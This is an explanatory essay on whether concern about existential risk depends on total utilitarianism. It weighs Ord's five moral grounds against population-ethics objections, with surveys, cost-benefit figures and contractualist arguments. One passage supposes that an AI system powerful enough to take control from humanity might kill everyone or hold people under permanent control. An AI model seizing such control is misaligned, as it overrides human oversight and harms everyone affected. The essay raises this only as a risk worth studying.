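# Is Existential Risk a Concern Only for Total Utilitarians? Toby Ord's Five Moral Grounds

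## The objection and the outline of Ord's reply

An existential risk is a risk of existential catastrophe, which the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord defines in *The Precipice* (2020) as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. In the Future of Life Institute's *The Precipice* (2020), a podcast interview about the book, Ord described this potential as the set of all the futures that people could still bring about. Extinction would leave only one future, with nobody in it. A collapse of civilization without recovery, or a dystopia that nobody can escape, would leave only meagre futures. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about one in six.

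Most people would agree that an existential catastrophe would be bad, but they disagree about how bad and why. Critics say that the special urgency of existential risk depends on total utilitarianism, a contested moral theory on which the main loss is the happiness of vast numbers of people who would never be born. Ord replies that there are five moral grounds for concern, and that a person needs to accept only one of them.

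### The value of adding people

The question underlying the criticism is whether adding a happy person makes the world better. It belongs to population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy about choices that affect who will exist.

On the total view it does, because an outcome is better, other things equal, the greater its sum of wellbeing. Total utilitarianism adds the claim that we ought to do whatever brings about the best outcome. Someone can accept the total view without accepting this claim. For instance, they might think the world would be better if a couple had a happy child but deny that the couple has any duty to have one.

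On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better only if it is better for someone. A person who never exists doesn't miss out on anything, so supporters of the view usually treat adding happy people as neutral. In *Toby Ord on why the long-term future of humanity matters*, an interview with Wiblin (2017), Ord gave the view's slogan as "ethics is about making people happy, not about making happy people". But few supporters are neutral about creating people whose lives would be torture. Most therefore adopt the asymmetry, which holds that adding a miserable life makes an outcome worse but adding a happy life does not make it better.

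A simple example shows how these positions differ. Two people each have a lifetime wellbeing of 10. Someone can add a third person, with a wellbeing of either 6 or −6, without making the other two better or worse off.

| View | Add a person at 6 | Add a person at −6 |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | Better (the sum rises from 20 to 26) | Worse (the sum falls from 20 to 14) |
| Simple person-affecting view | Neither better nor worse | Neither better nor worse |
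| Person-affecting view with the asymmetry | Neither better nor worse | Worse |

A total utilitarian accepts the ranking in the first row and adds that anyone who can create the happy person ought to, unless they can do something better.

### Parfit's comparison

Derek Parfit, under whom Ord later studied, applied the question to extinction at the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each outcome is worse than the one before, and Parfit asked which of the two differences is greater. As Jim Holt recounts in The New York Review of Books, Parfit guessed that most people would choose the difference between peace and the 99% war, but he thought the difference between the 99% war and the war that kills everyone was "very much greater".

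In a world of 8 billion people, the 99% war kills 7.92 billion, and killing the rest adds 80 million deaths. If we count only deaths, going from peace to the 99% war is 99 times as bad as going from that war to extinction. The total view also counts everyone who would have lived later. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) quotes a figure of 10<sup>16</sup> future lives of normal length, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers conservative. Those lives still happen if the survivors of the 99% war rebuild, but not if everyone dies. Killing the last 1% therefore means losing 80 million lives plus 10<sup>16</sup> more, over a million times the loss from killing the first 99%.

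This result assumes that future lives would be good on balance and that the survivors would be likely to recover. If future lives were bad on balance, the same sum would make extinction a gain. Let N be the present population, F the number of future lives if civilization continues, and p the chance of recovery after the 99% war, with every life counted equally. The 99% war causes an expected loss of 0.99N + (1 − p)F lives, and going from there to extinction loses another 0.01N + pF. Because F is much larger than N, the second loss is greater whenever p is even slightly above one half. If p is low, most of the loss comes from the 99% war, which is why Ord counts an unrecoverable collapse as an existential catastrophe alongside extinction.

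On a person-affecting view that treats adding happy people as neutral, F drops out of the comparison. That leaves 7.92 billion deaths against 80 million, so the answer Parfit expected from most people is correct.

### The objection in premises

Set out in full, the objection runs as follows.

1. Extinction is uniquely bad, meaning far worse than a catastrophe that kills almost everyone, only because future people will not exist.
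2. Their non-existence is bad only on the total view.
3. Most people reject the total view.
4. So most people need not share the concern about existential risk.

Hilary Greaves (2016), who shares the concern about extinction, gave one of the clearest statements of its link to population ethics in *Extinction risk and population ethics*, which contrasts a "dismissive" view of extinction with a "serious" one. On the dismissive view, extinction is bad only because of the suffering on the way to it, a "relatively moderate" amount, so very small risks deserve little worry. On the serious view, the lives that never happen are an astronomical loss, and reducing the risk even by a tiny amount is among the most important things anyone can do. Greaves traced the dismissive view to person-affecting ethics and the serious view to the total view, then argued that no coherent version of person-affecting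 ethics exists. This argument defends the total view, so it will not help anyone who remains unconvinced by that view.

Greaves also assumed, for the sake of argument, that only welfare matters, setting aside goods such as knowledge, beauty and shared culture. This does no harm when comparing theories of population, but several of Ord's grounds rest on those goods, or on duties and virtues that a ranking of outcomes leaves out.

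In *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (*Radical Philosophy*, 2023), the philosopher Alice Crary attacks longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future is a moral priority. She says two claims set longtermists apart from others in population ethics: that humanity now stands at a uniquely dangerous moment, and that any additional person with adequate wellbeing makes the world better. These claims, she argues, make dying out in a few thousand years look worse by many orders of magnitude than surviving into the distant future. This is close to the first two premises. But Crary thinks the whole debate is empty, because it presupposes a detached standpoint from which nobody can see just and unjust relationships, so she does not reject the total view in favour of neutrality about extra people. Her essay does not discuss humanity's past, its virtues or its place in the universe as reasons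 for concern.

Crary is angriest about how longtermists rank disasters. She writes that they treat disasters that leave some people alive as less urgent, including the deaths that climate change is already causing, mostly among groups that have long suffered injustice. She also warns that stakes so large could seem to justify almost any means, even the near-term deaths of millions, and credits another critic, Émile Torres, with stressing this point in a 2021 essay, "Against Longtermism".

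Holt's review, from February 2021, is friendlier but finds two weaknesses in the book, one of which concerns why anyone should care about existential risk. In Holt's reading, Ord's reasons mix utilitarian happiness with "ideal goods" such as knowledge and beauty, so Holt does not accuse Ord of relying on total utilitarianism alone. But Holt thinks these reasons do not fully explain why the living should make sacrifices for people who would otherwise never exist. Holt adds another reason for concern, borrowed from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, which is that much of what people do now would lose its point if humanity were about to end.

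The other weakness concerns how much to sacrifice. If a century of civilization is worth V and the risk of extinction is one in six every century, humanity can expect six centuries, counting this one (1 + 5/6 + (5/6)² + … = 6), worth 6V in total. Halving the risk permanently doubles this to 12V. Removing every risk except the natural ones, at one in 10,000 per century, raises it to 10,000V. Each further cut in risk adds more value than the last, and Holt sees no point short of bankruptcy at which the sacrifices would stop.

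Much here depends on the cut being permanent. If people halve the risk for this century only, and it then returns to one in six, the expected value rises from 6V to 6.5V, a gain of half a century's value. The runaway sum is also a problem only for reasons whose weight grows with the length of the future, and the badness of billions of deaths today does not depend on that length.

### What people say when asked

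The third premise needs evidence about what most people believe, and neither Crary nor Holt offers any. Schubert and colleagues first surveyed 183 Americans, 78% of whom called human extinction bad. When asked whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence, the same participants averaged 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, slightly above the midpoint of 4. On average, then, they neither clearly rejected nor clearly endorsed this idea, which underlies the total view. People who agreed with it more were more likely to find extinction bad, but the correlation was weak (r = 0.22), so views about adding happy people account for only about 5% of the variation in answers about extinction.

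The researchers then ran a version of Parfit's comparison with 80% in place of 99%. Participants ranked no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the first difference or the second was greater. The researchers counted those who chose the second, between 80% and 100%, as finding extinction uniquely bad. A control group saw only the three outcomes. Other groups read about zebras instead of humans, about people becoming unable to have children instead of dying, about the long-term consequences of each outcome, or about a very long future "better than today in every conceivable way" for any humanity that survives. The table gives the share in each group that found extinction uniquely bad.

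| Group | British (1,251 people) | American (855) | Oxford students (196) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | |
| Sterilization | 47% | 29% | |
| Long-term consequences mentioned | 50% | 39% | |
| Very long and very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Parfit's guess about most people was right, and by a wide margin, given that a figure of 80% leaves far more deaths for the final step than 99% does. But the answers changed a lot when people had the future in mind. In Britain, a short text about long-term consequences doubled the share. Many participants in the control group had apparently overlooked the future rather than dismissed it. Every change was statistically significant except the one for sterilization in the American sample.

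The result for the very good future is ambiguous, because those participants also learned that extinction would mean the permanent loss of all human knowledge and culture. Some of them may have been responding to that loss rather than to the missing happy lives. The comparison with the control group therefore doesn't prove that people reject the value of the future, or that the 77% agree with total utilitarians.

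Later surveys support the finding that most people think extinction would be bad. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found that 66% and 69% of two American samples and 70% of a Chinese sample said extinction within a century would be bad, while fewer than one in ten said it would be good. Participants agreed most strongly with three reasons, none of which is that a larger sum of happiness is better: the loss of all human progress, the failure of a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who die.

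### Five grounds, any one of which is enough

Ord has some sympathy with people who distrust the arithmetic in older arguments, which often multiplied a tiny chance of extinction by something like 10<sup>30</sup> future people. He told the Future of Life Institute that this had always seemed "a bit like a trick", even though no step in it was plainly wrong. He also said that people from the humanities found it alarming that anyone would make moral decisions this way. He wanted to replace it with several reasons drawn from principles that many people already accept.

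Chapter 2 of the book, Ord's *Existential risk* (2020), sets out the five grounds. The first is the present, because a catastrophe would kill or ruin the people alive at the time. The second is the future, with everything that later generations could enjoy and achieve. The third is the past, because earlier generations built an inheritance that this one holds in trust. The fourth is civilizational virtue, since a humanity that gambles with its whole future is reckless and impatient. The fifth is cosmic significance, the possibility that the only intelligent life in the universe is here. In the 2017 conversation with Wiblin, Ord gave an earlier list that included great achievements as a separate reason and left out the present. He also answered the objection there, saying that person-affecting views, even if someone finds a version that works, count only against the appeal to the wellbeing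 of future people and leave the other reasons "untouched".

The five grounds answer different parts of the objection. The appeals to the past, civilizational virtue and cosmic significance are meant to show that extinction could be uniquely bad for reasons other than the absence of future people, which would make the first premise false. The appeal to the future challenges the second premise, if later generations can matter without the total view. The appeal to the present doesn't challenge either premise, because it gives no reason to think the death of the last 1% is worse than the deaths of the other 99%. It challenges the conclusion, because something can be well worth preventing without being uniquely bad.

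Ord made a looser appeal in an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*. The interview is mostly about the risks themselves, but early on Ord said that one can make a compelling case to everyone by pointing to the destruction of everything they value and of "all cultural traditions that they've ever strived to protect". This appeal needs no moral theory, because anyone who cares about the survival of a language, a religion or a science has a reason to want people to be there to carry it on.

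### The weak claim and the strong claim

Ord's reply needs only one of its five grounds to succeed. In the interview with the Future of Life Institute, he said that nobody has to accept all the arguments, and that "if any one of these arguments works for you" you have reasons to care. This gives the case its breadth, because refuting one ground does not refute the others. But the grounds must be independent of the total view. If recklessness with the future were a vice only because of the happiness at stake, the appeal to virtue would depend on the total view.

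Ord's "reasons to care" amounts to a weak claim, that people with many different moral views have a serious reason to reduce existential risk. The strong claim is that reducing it should take priority over other large problems, such as global poverty. The book goes beyond the weak claim in places. Holt quotes its statement that safeguarding humanity's future "could well be our most important duty", and argues that Ord's reasoning commits him to ranking it above poverty and climate change, although Ord does not say so explicitly.

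If a person accepts at least one of the five grounds, that is enough to establish the weak claim for them, provided that each ground supplies a serious reason by itself. It is not enough to establish the strong claim, because the grounds may differ in strength and the person may accept only the weakest. The strong claim would hold for everyone only if each ground alone outweighed the case for relieving poverty. A person who accepts several grounds has more reason than a person who accepts one, but how much more depends on how far the grounds overlap.

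Public opinion shows the same gap. In one of Coleman and colleagues' American samples, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority when they considered it in isolation. Another American sample ranked it against seven other problems and placed it below health care, poverty, education, homelessness and law and order, and above only transportation and car crashes. Participants in the second sample could accept all of Ord's disjunction without changing their ranking.

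## The present: the deaths of people now alive

Ord told the Future of Life Institute that "the most obvious reasons" for concern lie in the present. Almost any realistic existential catastrophe would cut short the lives of everyone alive at the time, and they would see the downfall of everything they cared about. This is bad on nearly every moral view. The exceptions are unusual, such as the Epicurean doctrine that death harms nobody because the dead no longer exist to suffer it. Someone who thinks that adding happy people is neutral can still want to prevent billions of deaths. But Ord doesn't rely on this ground, and said in the same interview that the long-term future moves him most.

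### What a small cut in the risk is worth

About 8.2 billion people are alive. A policy that lowers the chance of extinction in the near future by 0.01 percentage points, say from 0.50% to 0.49%, saves 820,000 lives in expectation (8.2 billion × 0.0001). It has a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. If a charity can save a life for $5,000, the policy saves more lives in expectation than the same money given to the charity, as long as it costs less than $4.1 billion.

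The figure shrinks if we count years of life instead of lives. If the charity's $5,000 saves a small child who can expect another 60 years, each year of life costs $83. People now alive have about 40 years left on average, so each of the 820,000 lives counts for less than the child's. The figure shrinks further if the catastrophe is decades away. Suppose it comes in 50 years, when half of today's people have died and the rest have an average of 20 years left.

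| What the 0.01-point cut saves | Amount | Worth at the charity's price |
|---|---|---|
| Lives, if extinction is near | 820,000 lives | $4.1 billion |
| Years of life, if extinction is near | 32.8 million years | $2.7 billion |
| Years of life of today's people, if extinction is 50 years away | 8.2 million years | $0.7 billion |

An extinction 150 years from now would kill no one alive today. Ord's wording includes the victims of such an extinction, because he speaks of the people alive when the catastrophe happens. This reading is compatible with neutrality about adding people. If people exist in 2170, killing them will be bad for them, even if their never existing would not have been bad.

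Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, made an early attempt at the whole calculation. He assumed that extinction would deprive 7.6 billion people of an average of 32.5 years of life each, and that the risk of extinction over the century was 1%, spread evenly across the years. He then imagined a project costing $1 billion a year, or $100 billion in total, that would reduce the century's risk from 1% to 0.99%, the same 0.01-percentage-point cut as in the example. After allowing for uncertainty in the inputs, he estimated an average cost of $9,200 per year of life saved, with a range from $1,500 to $26,000.

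That is over a hundred times the charity's $83. Lewis accepted that the best global health programmes do better, but noted that rich countries' health services often pay more for an extra year of life. The result depends heavily on the assumed risk and on how easily money reduces it, and there is no track record for either. If we replace the 1% with Ord's one in six, treat all of that as extinction risk, and assume the money cuts it by the same proportion, the cost falls to about $550 per year of life, which is still more than the charity's.

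### The cost-benefit case for governments

The $5,000 benchmark is too low for governments, which already spend far more than that to save one of their own citizens. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2024), argue that the United States should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations do not matter. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Combining Ord's estimates for AI (10%), engineered pandemics (3%) and full-scale nuclear war (5%) gives a risk of at least 17% over the next century, or about 1.85% per decade. On these numbers, an American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

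They then consider a ten-year package of measures, including prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They estimate that it would cost less than $400 billion and lower the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points.

1. A global catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion of at most 9 billion people, so the package lowers each American's chance of death by about 0.055 percentage points.
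2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. The US Department of Transportation values a statistical life, meaning one life saved through small cuts in many people's risk, at $7 million or more. At $7 million, the lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years, the highest rate that US regulators use, leaves $646 billion.

About 80% of the years of life saved by the package would go to Americans alive today, and their share of the benefit, $517 billion, exceeds the package's cost by itself. With the inputs that Shulman and Thornley think most reasonable, including a 0.5-point cut in risk instead of 0.1, the total benefit is over 20 times the cost.

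The weakest part of the argument is the claim that the package would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it only by asking readers to imagine all the ways the world might be, given present evidence, and to agree that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them. Their case for the pandemic measures doesn't rely on such a guess. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have come about once a century. Lowering the annual chance of another from 1% to 0.8% is therefore worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the measures cost.

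This is good evidence for the weak claim but does not establish the strong one. Worldwide, a 0.1-point cut in the risk saves at least 5 million lives in expectation, so the package costs up to $80,000 per life. With a 0.5-point cut, the cost falls to $16,000. Either figure is a bargain for a government that values a life at $7 million, but a charity that saves a life for $5,000 is still more cost-effective. The best measures in the package may be much cheaper than average, so some of them might match the charity.

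Cost-benefit analysis also sets a limit on spending that many longtermists would find too low. A government that treated the loss of future generations as an overwhelming moral loss would keep spending long after it had funded everything in the package. It might build underground colonies whose residents could never leave, or cut pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in risk. Shulman and Thornley think that voters would reject such a policy and that it would achieve little extra, because the best measures would already have funding and the remaining ones would partly duplicate them. They imagine a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than a thousand people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, which gives a combined risk of 1%. Halving either chance lowers the combined risk by half a percentage point, but then halving the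 other lowers it by only a quarter of a point.

### Extinction that shortens nobody's life

Ord mentioned an exception to his rule about realistic catastrophes, in which everyone painlessly disappears at the end of their natural lives. A more plausible version is that everyone decides not to have children. In practice the last generation would probably suffer, with nobody to nurse them or grow their food, and some would grieve that their work had no successors. The appeal to the present covers all these harms, because they happen to people who exist. But if machines provided the care and everyone gladly consented, the appeal would give no reason to object, even though the outcome would still be an existential catastrophe by Ord's definition. The British answers about sterilization in Schubert and colleagues' survey suggest that many people would object anyway.

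Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argues that extinction would be wrong only because of harms to existing people. *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017) starts from T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Only individuals can reject a principle, and only because of how it affects them or other individuals, so the objection that the universe would be worse does not count. Finneron-Burns considers four possible reasons why extinction is wrong: people would not be born, rational life and civilization would be lost, existing people would suffer pain or death, and existing people would suffer psychological trauma. Only the last two pass the contractualist test.

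She rejects the first reason, arguing that a person must bear some burden in order to object. If we follow a principle that allows us not to create someone, that person never exists and so bears no burden. On this account, existence makes it possible to have interests but is not itself an interest. She adds that if possible people could object to not being created, they might be able to object to almost everything we do, since most acts affect who will be born.

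Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, reply that interests include benefits as well as burdens. They draw on Parfit's last paper, in which he held that coming into existence can be good for someone without being better for them than never existing. Parfit proposed that one outcome is in one way worse than another if it benefits people less than the other would have. The person with a complaint is then someone who exists in the other outcome and is glad to exist. Beard and Kaczmarek answer the worry about endless objections by arguing that a claim to be created can weigh less than the claim of someone who exists anyway.

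They conclude only that contractualism leaves room for the claims of possible people, and do not think their arguments could force a contractualist to accept those claims. Even a contractualist who does accept them may not conclude that extinction is a very large loss. Scanlon's theory compares individual objections rather than simply adding them up, so a trillion possible people do not automatically have a stronger case than one.

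The same feature weakens the appeal to 820,000 lives, because that figure is also a sum across people. Each person stands to lose only a 1 in 10,000 chance of survival, and a contractualist might give more weight to a child who faces a much larger risk from malaria. On Finneron-Burns's view, we therefore have a serious reason to prevent a violent extinction, but not necessarily a stronger reason than we have to save people in other ways.

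The asymmetry raises a different difficulty for those who add up harms across people, because it counts only the miserable future lives. If one in a thousand of 10<sup>16</sup> future lives were miserable, there would be over a thousand such lives for every person alive today. They might then conclude that the deaths of everyone now alive are the lesser evil. To keep the appeal to the present, they need to limit how far future misery can outweigh the claims of existing people, or expect that survivors would prevent more misery than they suffered.

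### Where this ground recommends something different

A refuge is a shelter stocked and staffed so that a small group can survive a catastrophe and rebuild. It would save only a small portion of the people now alive, so this ground gives little reason to build one, though it might preserve humanity's whole future. Shulman and Thornley would fund refuges only as far as living people want to pay for them out of moral concern. If each American would give $5 a year, the total would be $1.65 billion annually.

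Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at about 5%, but the chance of an existential catastrophe from one at only 0.1%, because humanity would probably recover. Someone concerned with the people such a war would kill therefore has reason to rank it higher than someone concerned mainly with the long-term future does.

The disagreement is sharpest over superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people across almost every field. It might kill everyone, but it might also cure ageing. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when people now alive should want it, and compares them to a patient considering risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. Without superintelligence, they have about 40 years left on average. If it succeeded and gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching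 it immediately would therefore give them a longer expected life than never launching it, provided the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%, because even a 3% chance of 1,400 years is an expected 42 years. If success added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the limit would be about 33%.

People could also wait while researchers make the system safer. Waiting has a cost, because people keep dying in the meantime. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best delay for many combinations of assumptions. These are the results when safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year:

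| Chance that launching now kills everyone | Best delay | Best delay, discounting future years at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years |

Giving extra weight to the worst-off shortens the delay, since old or sick people have less to lose and cannot wait as long. In many versions of the model, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly, then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it, when researchers can study the actual system. Bostrom cautions that this is not a policy recommendation. The paper leaves out the interests of people who might exist later, and it lists many ways a badly designed pause could backfire.

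The model probably overstates the harm of waiting. It gives everyone a constant 1 in 40 chance of dying each year, which produces the right average of 40 remaining years of life but puts too many of the deaths early. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.76% of the population, which is less than a third of the model's rate. At 0.76%, the eight-month delay in the table becomes about 11 years, or somewhat less once we allow for today's population growing older.

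Another problem with the 97% limit is that it comes from adding up years of life regardless of who gets them. By the same calculation, it would be worth killing 97% of people for certain to give 1,400 years to each of the rest. Few people who care about those now alive would agree to that.

Living people also want things that a count of years leaves out. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a commenter pointed out that people want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. The person who replied accepted this, but noted that people also want their parents to live, which is a reason to hurry. Some of those who might gain from haste still oppose it. Haggstrom, who was 58 when he wrote *full speed ahead*, calls the push to accelerate AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances and fears that AI could kill him before he reaches 65.

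Even with a more realistic death rate, the appeal to the present can conflict with concern for the future. Suppose that one more year of safety work would lower the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, and that a successful launch would have prevented that year's 62 million deaths. Waiting saves 8.2 million of today's people in expectation, far fewer than 62 million, so launching is better for them. If we also count 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, waiting saves ten trillion in expectation, so waiting is better.

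## The future: reasons to protect later generations without the total view

Someone can reject the total view and still want to prevent existential catastrophe for the sake of future generations. Extinction would leave no later generations to be harmed, but Ord argues in chapter 2 that it is only one kind of existential catastrophe. People who don't mind whether future generations exist usually do mind how well they live, so they should oppose a collapse that leaves every later generation badly off. And "most things that threaten extinction threaten such a collapse too". For example, an engineered pandemic that could kill everyone could also leave scattered survivors who never rebuild. Someone who is neutral about adding people would therefore support much the same policies as a total utilitarian.

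### What each view implies

Ord's *Appendix B* (2020), on population ethics, compares the total view with averaging and person-affecting views. On the simplest averaging view, an outcome is better if the average wellbeing of everyone who ever lives is higher. Extinction is then bad if future lives would have been better on average than past ones. If 100 billion people have lived so far with an average wellbeing of 5, another trillion lives at 10 would raise the overall average to about 9.5, while another trillion at 3 would lower it.

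Since the average could never rise above 10 in this example, the number of future people seems to matter little once it is large. Tarsney and Thomas, in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020), show that this changes when there is a large background population of lives that our choices cannot affect. Suppose there are M such lives with average wellbeing m, and survival would add F lives with average f. Survival then raises the overall average by F(f − m)/(M + F), which is close to F(f − m)/M if M is much larger than F. Giving n living people an extra b each raises it by about nb/M. Survival is therefore worth F(f − m)/(nb) times as much as the benefit to living people, a ratio that grows in proportion to F. Extinction can therefore be an astronomical loss on an averaging view. But past humans are far too few for M to exceed 10<sup>16</sup>, so the background would have to include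 animals or beings elsewhere. And if future lives would fall below the background average, extinction would be an astronomical gain by the same formula.

Person-affecting views are a harder problem for Ord. A collapse would change who meets whom and when they have children, so within a few generations no one alive would have existed without it. If their lives are worth living, the collapse is not worse for them, so on a strict person-affecting view it does them no harm. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, by Greaves and Ord, defines two strict views on which the same is true of a dystopia. Presentism counts only past and present people, and necessitarianism counts only people who will exist whatever we choose.

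Ord's argument works better on a wide person-affecting view, which holds that if people will exist either way, it is better that they be well off, whoever they turn out to be. Ord excludes "the most implausible" views from his claim. He presumably counts strict person-affecting views among these, because they imply that the misery of people we create is no reason against creating them.

On the asymmetry alone, only that misery counts. The table shows how each view ranks the three catastrophes against a flourishing future, leaving out the harm to people alive today.

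| View | Extinction | Collapse, with lives still worth living | Dystopia, with miserable lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | Enormous loss | Enormous loss | Even worse than extinction |
| Average view | Bad if future lives would have been better than past ones | Similar to extinction if few people live after it | Very bad |
| Strict person-affecting view | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral |
| Wide person-affecting view | Neutral | Bad | Very bad |
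| Asymmetry alone | Neutral, or good if some future lives would have been miserable | Neutral | Very bad |

### How much is at stake in a collapse

Aird (2021), in *Why I think The Precipice might understate the significance of population ethics*, shares Ord's priorities and finds the total view very plausible, but thinks the argument from collapse is overstated, partly because the stakes are far smaller without the total view. Relatedly, Mogensen argues in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that even for someone confident that survival would be good, the priority of reducing extinction risk may depend on exactly how good it would be.

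Bostrom estimated 10<sup>16</sup> future lives by assuming that a billion people could live on Earth for another billion years, with each life lasting about a century. On the total view, cutting the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points is therefore worth 10<sup>12</sup> lives. That is over a million times the 820,000 lives the same cut would save among people now alive.

On a wide person-affecting view, a collapse is bad only because the people who live after it have worse lives than people could have had. Suppose 10 million people survive at a time for a million years, again with lives of a century, and their wellbeing is 3 instead of 10. That makes 100 billion lives, each 7 points short, which is as bad as losing 70 billion lives at 10. Cutting the risk of this collapse by 0.01 percentage points is therefore worth 7 million lives. This is more than 820,000 but about 140,000 times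 less than the total view's 10<sup>12</sup>. Aird thinks such a drop in estimated value could put existential risk below causes where progress is more predictable, such as improving the welfare of animals in the near term.

The figure of 7 million also depends on the collapse lasting a million years. Aird finds it plausible that survivors would either recover or die out within a few thousand years. If either happened after a thousand years, only 100 million lives would be damaged, and the same cut in risk would be worth 7,000 lives. Neither outcome adds much to the loss on this view, because recovery restores good lives and extinction is neutral.

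Aird also objects that lives after a collapse might well be worth living. People in the distant past had no electricity or antibiotics, and many were presumably glad to be alive. Someone who accepts the asymmetry and cares about nothing else in the future would not count such a collapse as a loss.

Ord's claim that the same threats cause both extinction and collapse fits pandemics and nuclear war, but it is also less convincing for AI, which Ord considers the largest single risk. A system powerful enough to take control from humanity might kill everyone or keep them under its control permanently, but it is harder to see why it would leave survivors free in a collapsed civilization. On a person-affecting view, much of the case for AI safety would therefore have to rest on the danger to living people and the risk of dystopia.

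### Better lives rather than more lives

For people who accept the asymmetry, the possibility of dystopia makes the stakes enormous again. Suppose one project cuts the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, making a flourishing future more likely, and another cuts the chance of a dystopia with 10<sup>16</sup> miserable lives by the same amount. Under the asymmetry, the first project has no value for future people, while the second prevents 10<sup>12</sup> miserable lives in expectation. A total utilitarian would value both and might choose between them by cost. Someone who accepts the asymmetry has a reason to put the second first even if it costs far more. Aird says that if he held such a view, he would probably focus on dystopias and other futures with vast suffering.

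People who are neutral about the number of future lives can still want to prevent a lasting tyranny, or to pass on better institutions and a stable climate. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Greaves and MacAskill argue that the case for prioritizing the far future holds under several different assumptions about population ethics. But wanting to improve the future doesn't automatically give someone a reason to prevent extinction, so it supports Ord's concern with existential risk only where the risk is of a bad future.

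The philosopher Kieran Setiya defends neutrality in *The New Moral Mathematics*, a 2022 review of MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*. He calculates that if humanity lasts another million years at a tenth of its present population, 8 trillion more people will live. A one-in-a-million cut in the risk of extinction is then worth 8 million lives, so a utilitarian should choose it over saving a million people today. Setiya rejects this result. He thinks we should care about how well future people live, and "not about the number of good lives there will be". But he grants that we may be doing much less than we should about pandemics and nuclear war, so he can accept the weak claim while rejecting the strong one.

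The best-known objection to neutrality comes from the philosopher John Broome. A couple could have no child, a child with a wellbeing of 6, or the same child with a wellbeing of 8. If neutrality means that having the child is exactly as good as not having it, then the second and third outcomes are each exactly as good as the first, and so as good as each other. But 8 is clearly better than 6. Setiya replies that neutral options are "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they are not exactly equal. A career in philosophy might be on a par with one in poetry, and still be on a par with it if the philosophy job paid slightly more, although the higher pay would be an improvement.

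Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, answers Broome by restricting neutrality to cases where no other outcome would be better for the added person. Creating the child with wellbeing of 6 when it could have had 8 can then make things worse, even if the child is happy and nobody else suffers.

Neither answer helps with extinction. *Puzzles for everyone*, a reply to Setiya, points out that someone who is neutral about adding people cannot say that utopia is better than a barren rock. It also argues that neutrality doesn't remove the puzzles about quantity and quality, because they recur within a single life, where nobody thinks that extra good years are neutral. A defender of neutrality could accept both points and say that a barren rock is bad because art, knowledge or a shared history would be lost. That explanation would fit Ord's overall case, but it would not rest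 on the wellbeing of future people.

Steele gives a different reply to Setiya in *Neutrality and longtermism*. She argues that neutrality itself has longtermist implications, so longtermists' conclusions don't depend on one peculiar moral premise. This is plausible for the quality of future lives, where someone who accepts neutrality can agree with a total utilitarian, but the two still disagree about painless extinction.

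### Uncertainty about the total view

Many people who doubt the total view are not certain that it is false. Greaves and Ord argue that we should handle this uncertainty as we handle uncertainty about facts. People lock their bikes even when the chance of theft that day is under 5%, because locking a bike is much less trouble than losing it. In the same way, we can multiply the value of an option on each moral theory by our credence in that theory (how likely we think it is to be true) and add up the results.

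Suppose someone has 1% credence in the total view and 99% in a view on which only existing people count, and can either save 10 million existing people or cut the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points. Saving the 10 million is worth 10<sup>7</sup> lives on both views. On the total view, cutting the risk is worth an additional 10<sup>12</sup> future lives, which count as 10<sup>10</sup> at 1% credence. That is a thousand times the value of saving the 10 million, so cutting the risk is better unless the person's credence in the total view is below about one in 100,000.

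Greaves and Ord use more cautious numbers. They assume that humanity can expect another million years, with 7 billion people per century, and that the present generation could give up 0.1% of its lifetime wellbeing to lower the risk of extinction by one in 100,000. This sacrifice gives up wellbeing equivalent to 7 million lives and saves an expected 700 million. On the total view, that is a net gain of 693 million lives, 99 times the loss of 7 million on the person-affecting view. A credence in the total view of about 1% is therefore enough to favour the sacrifice.

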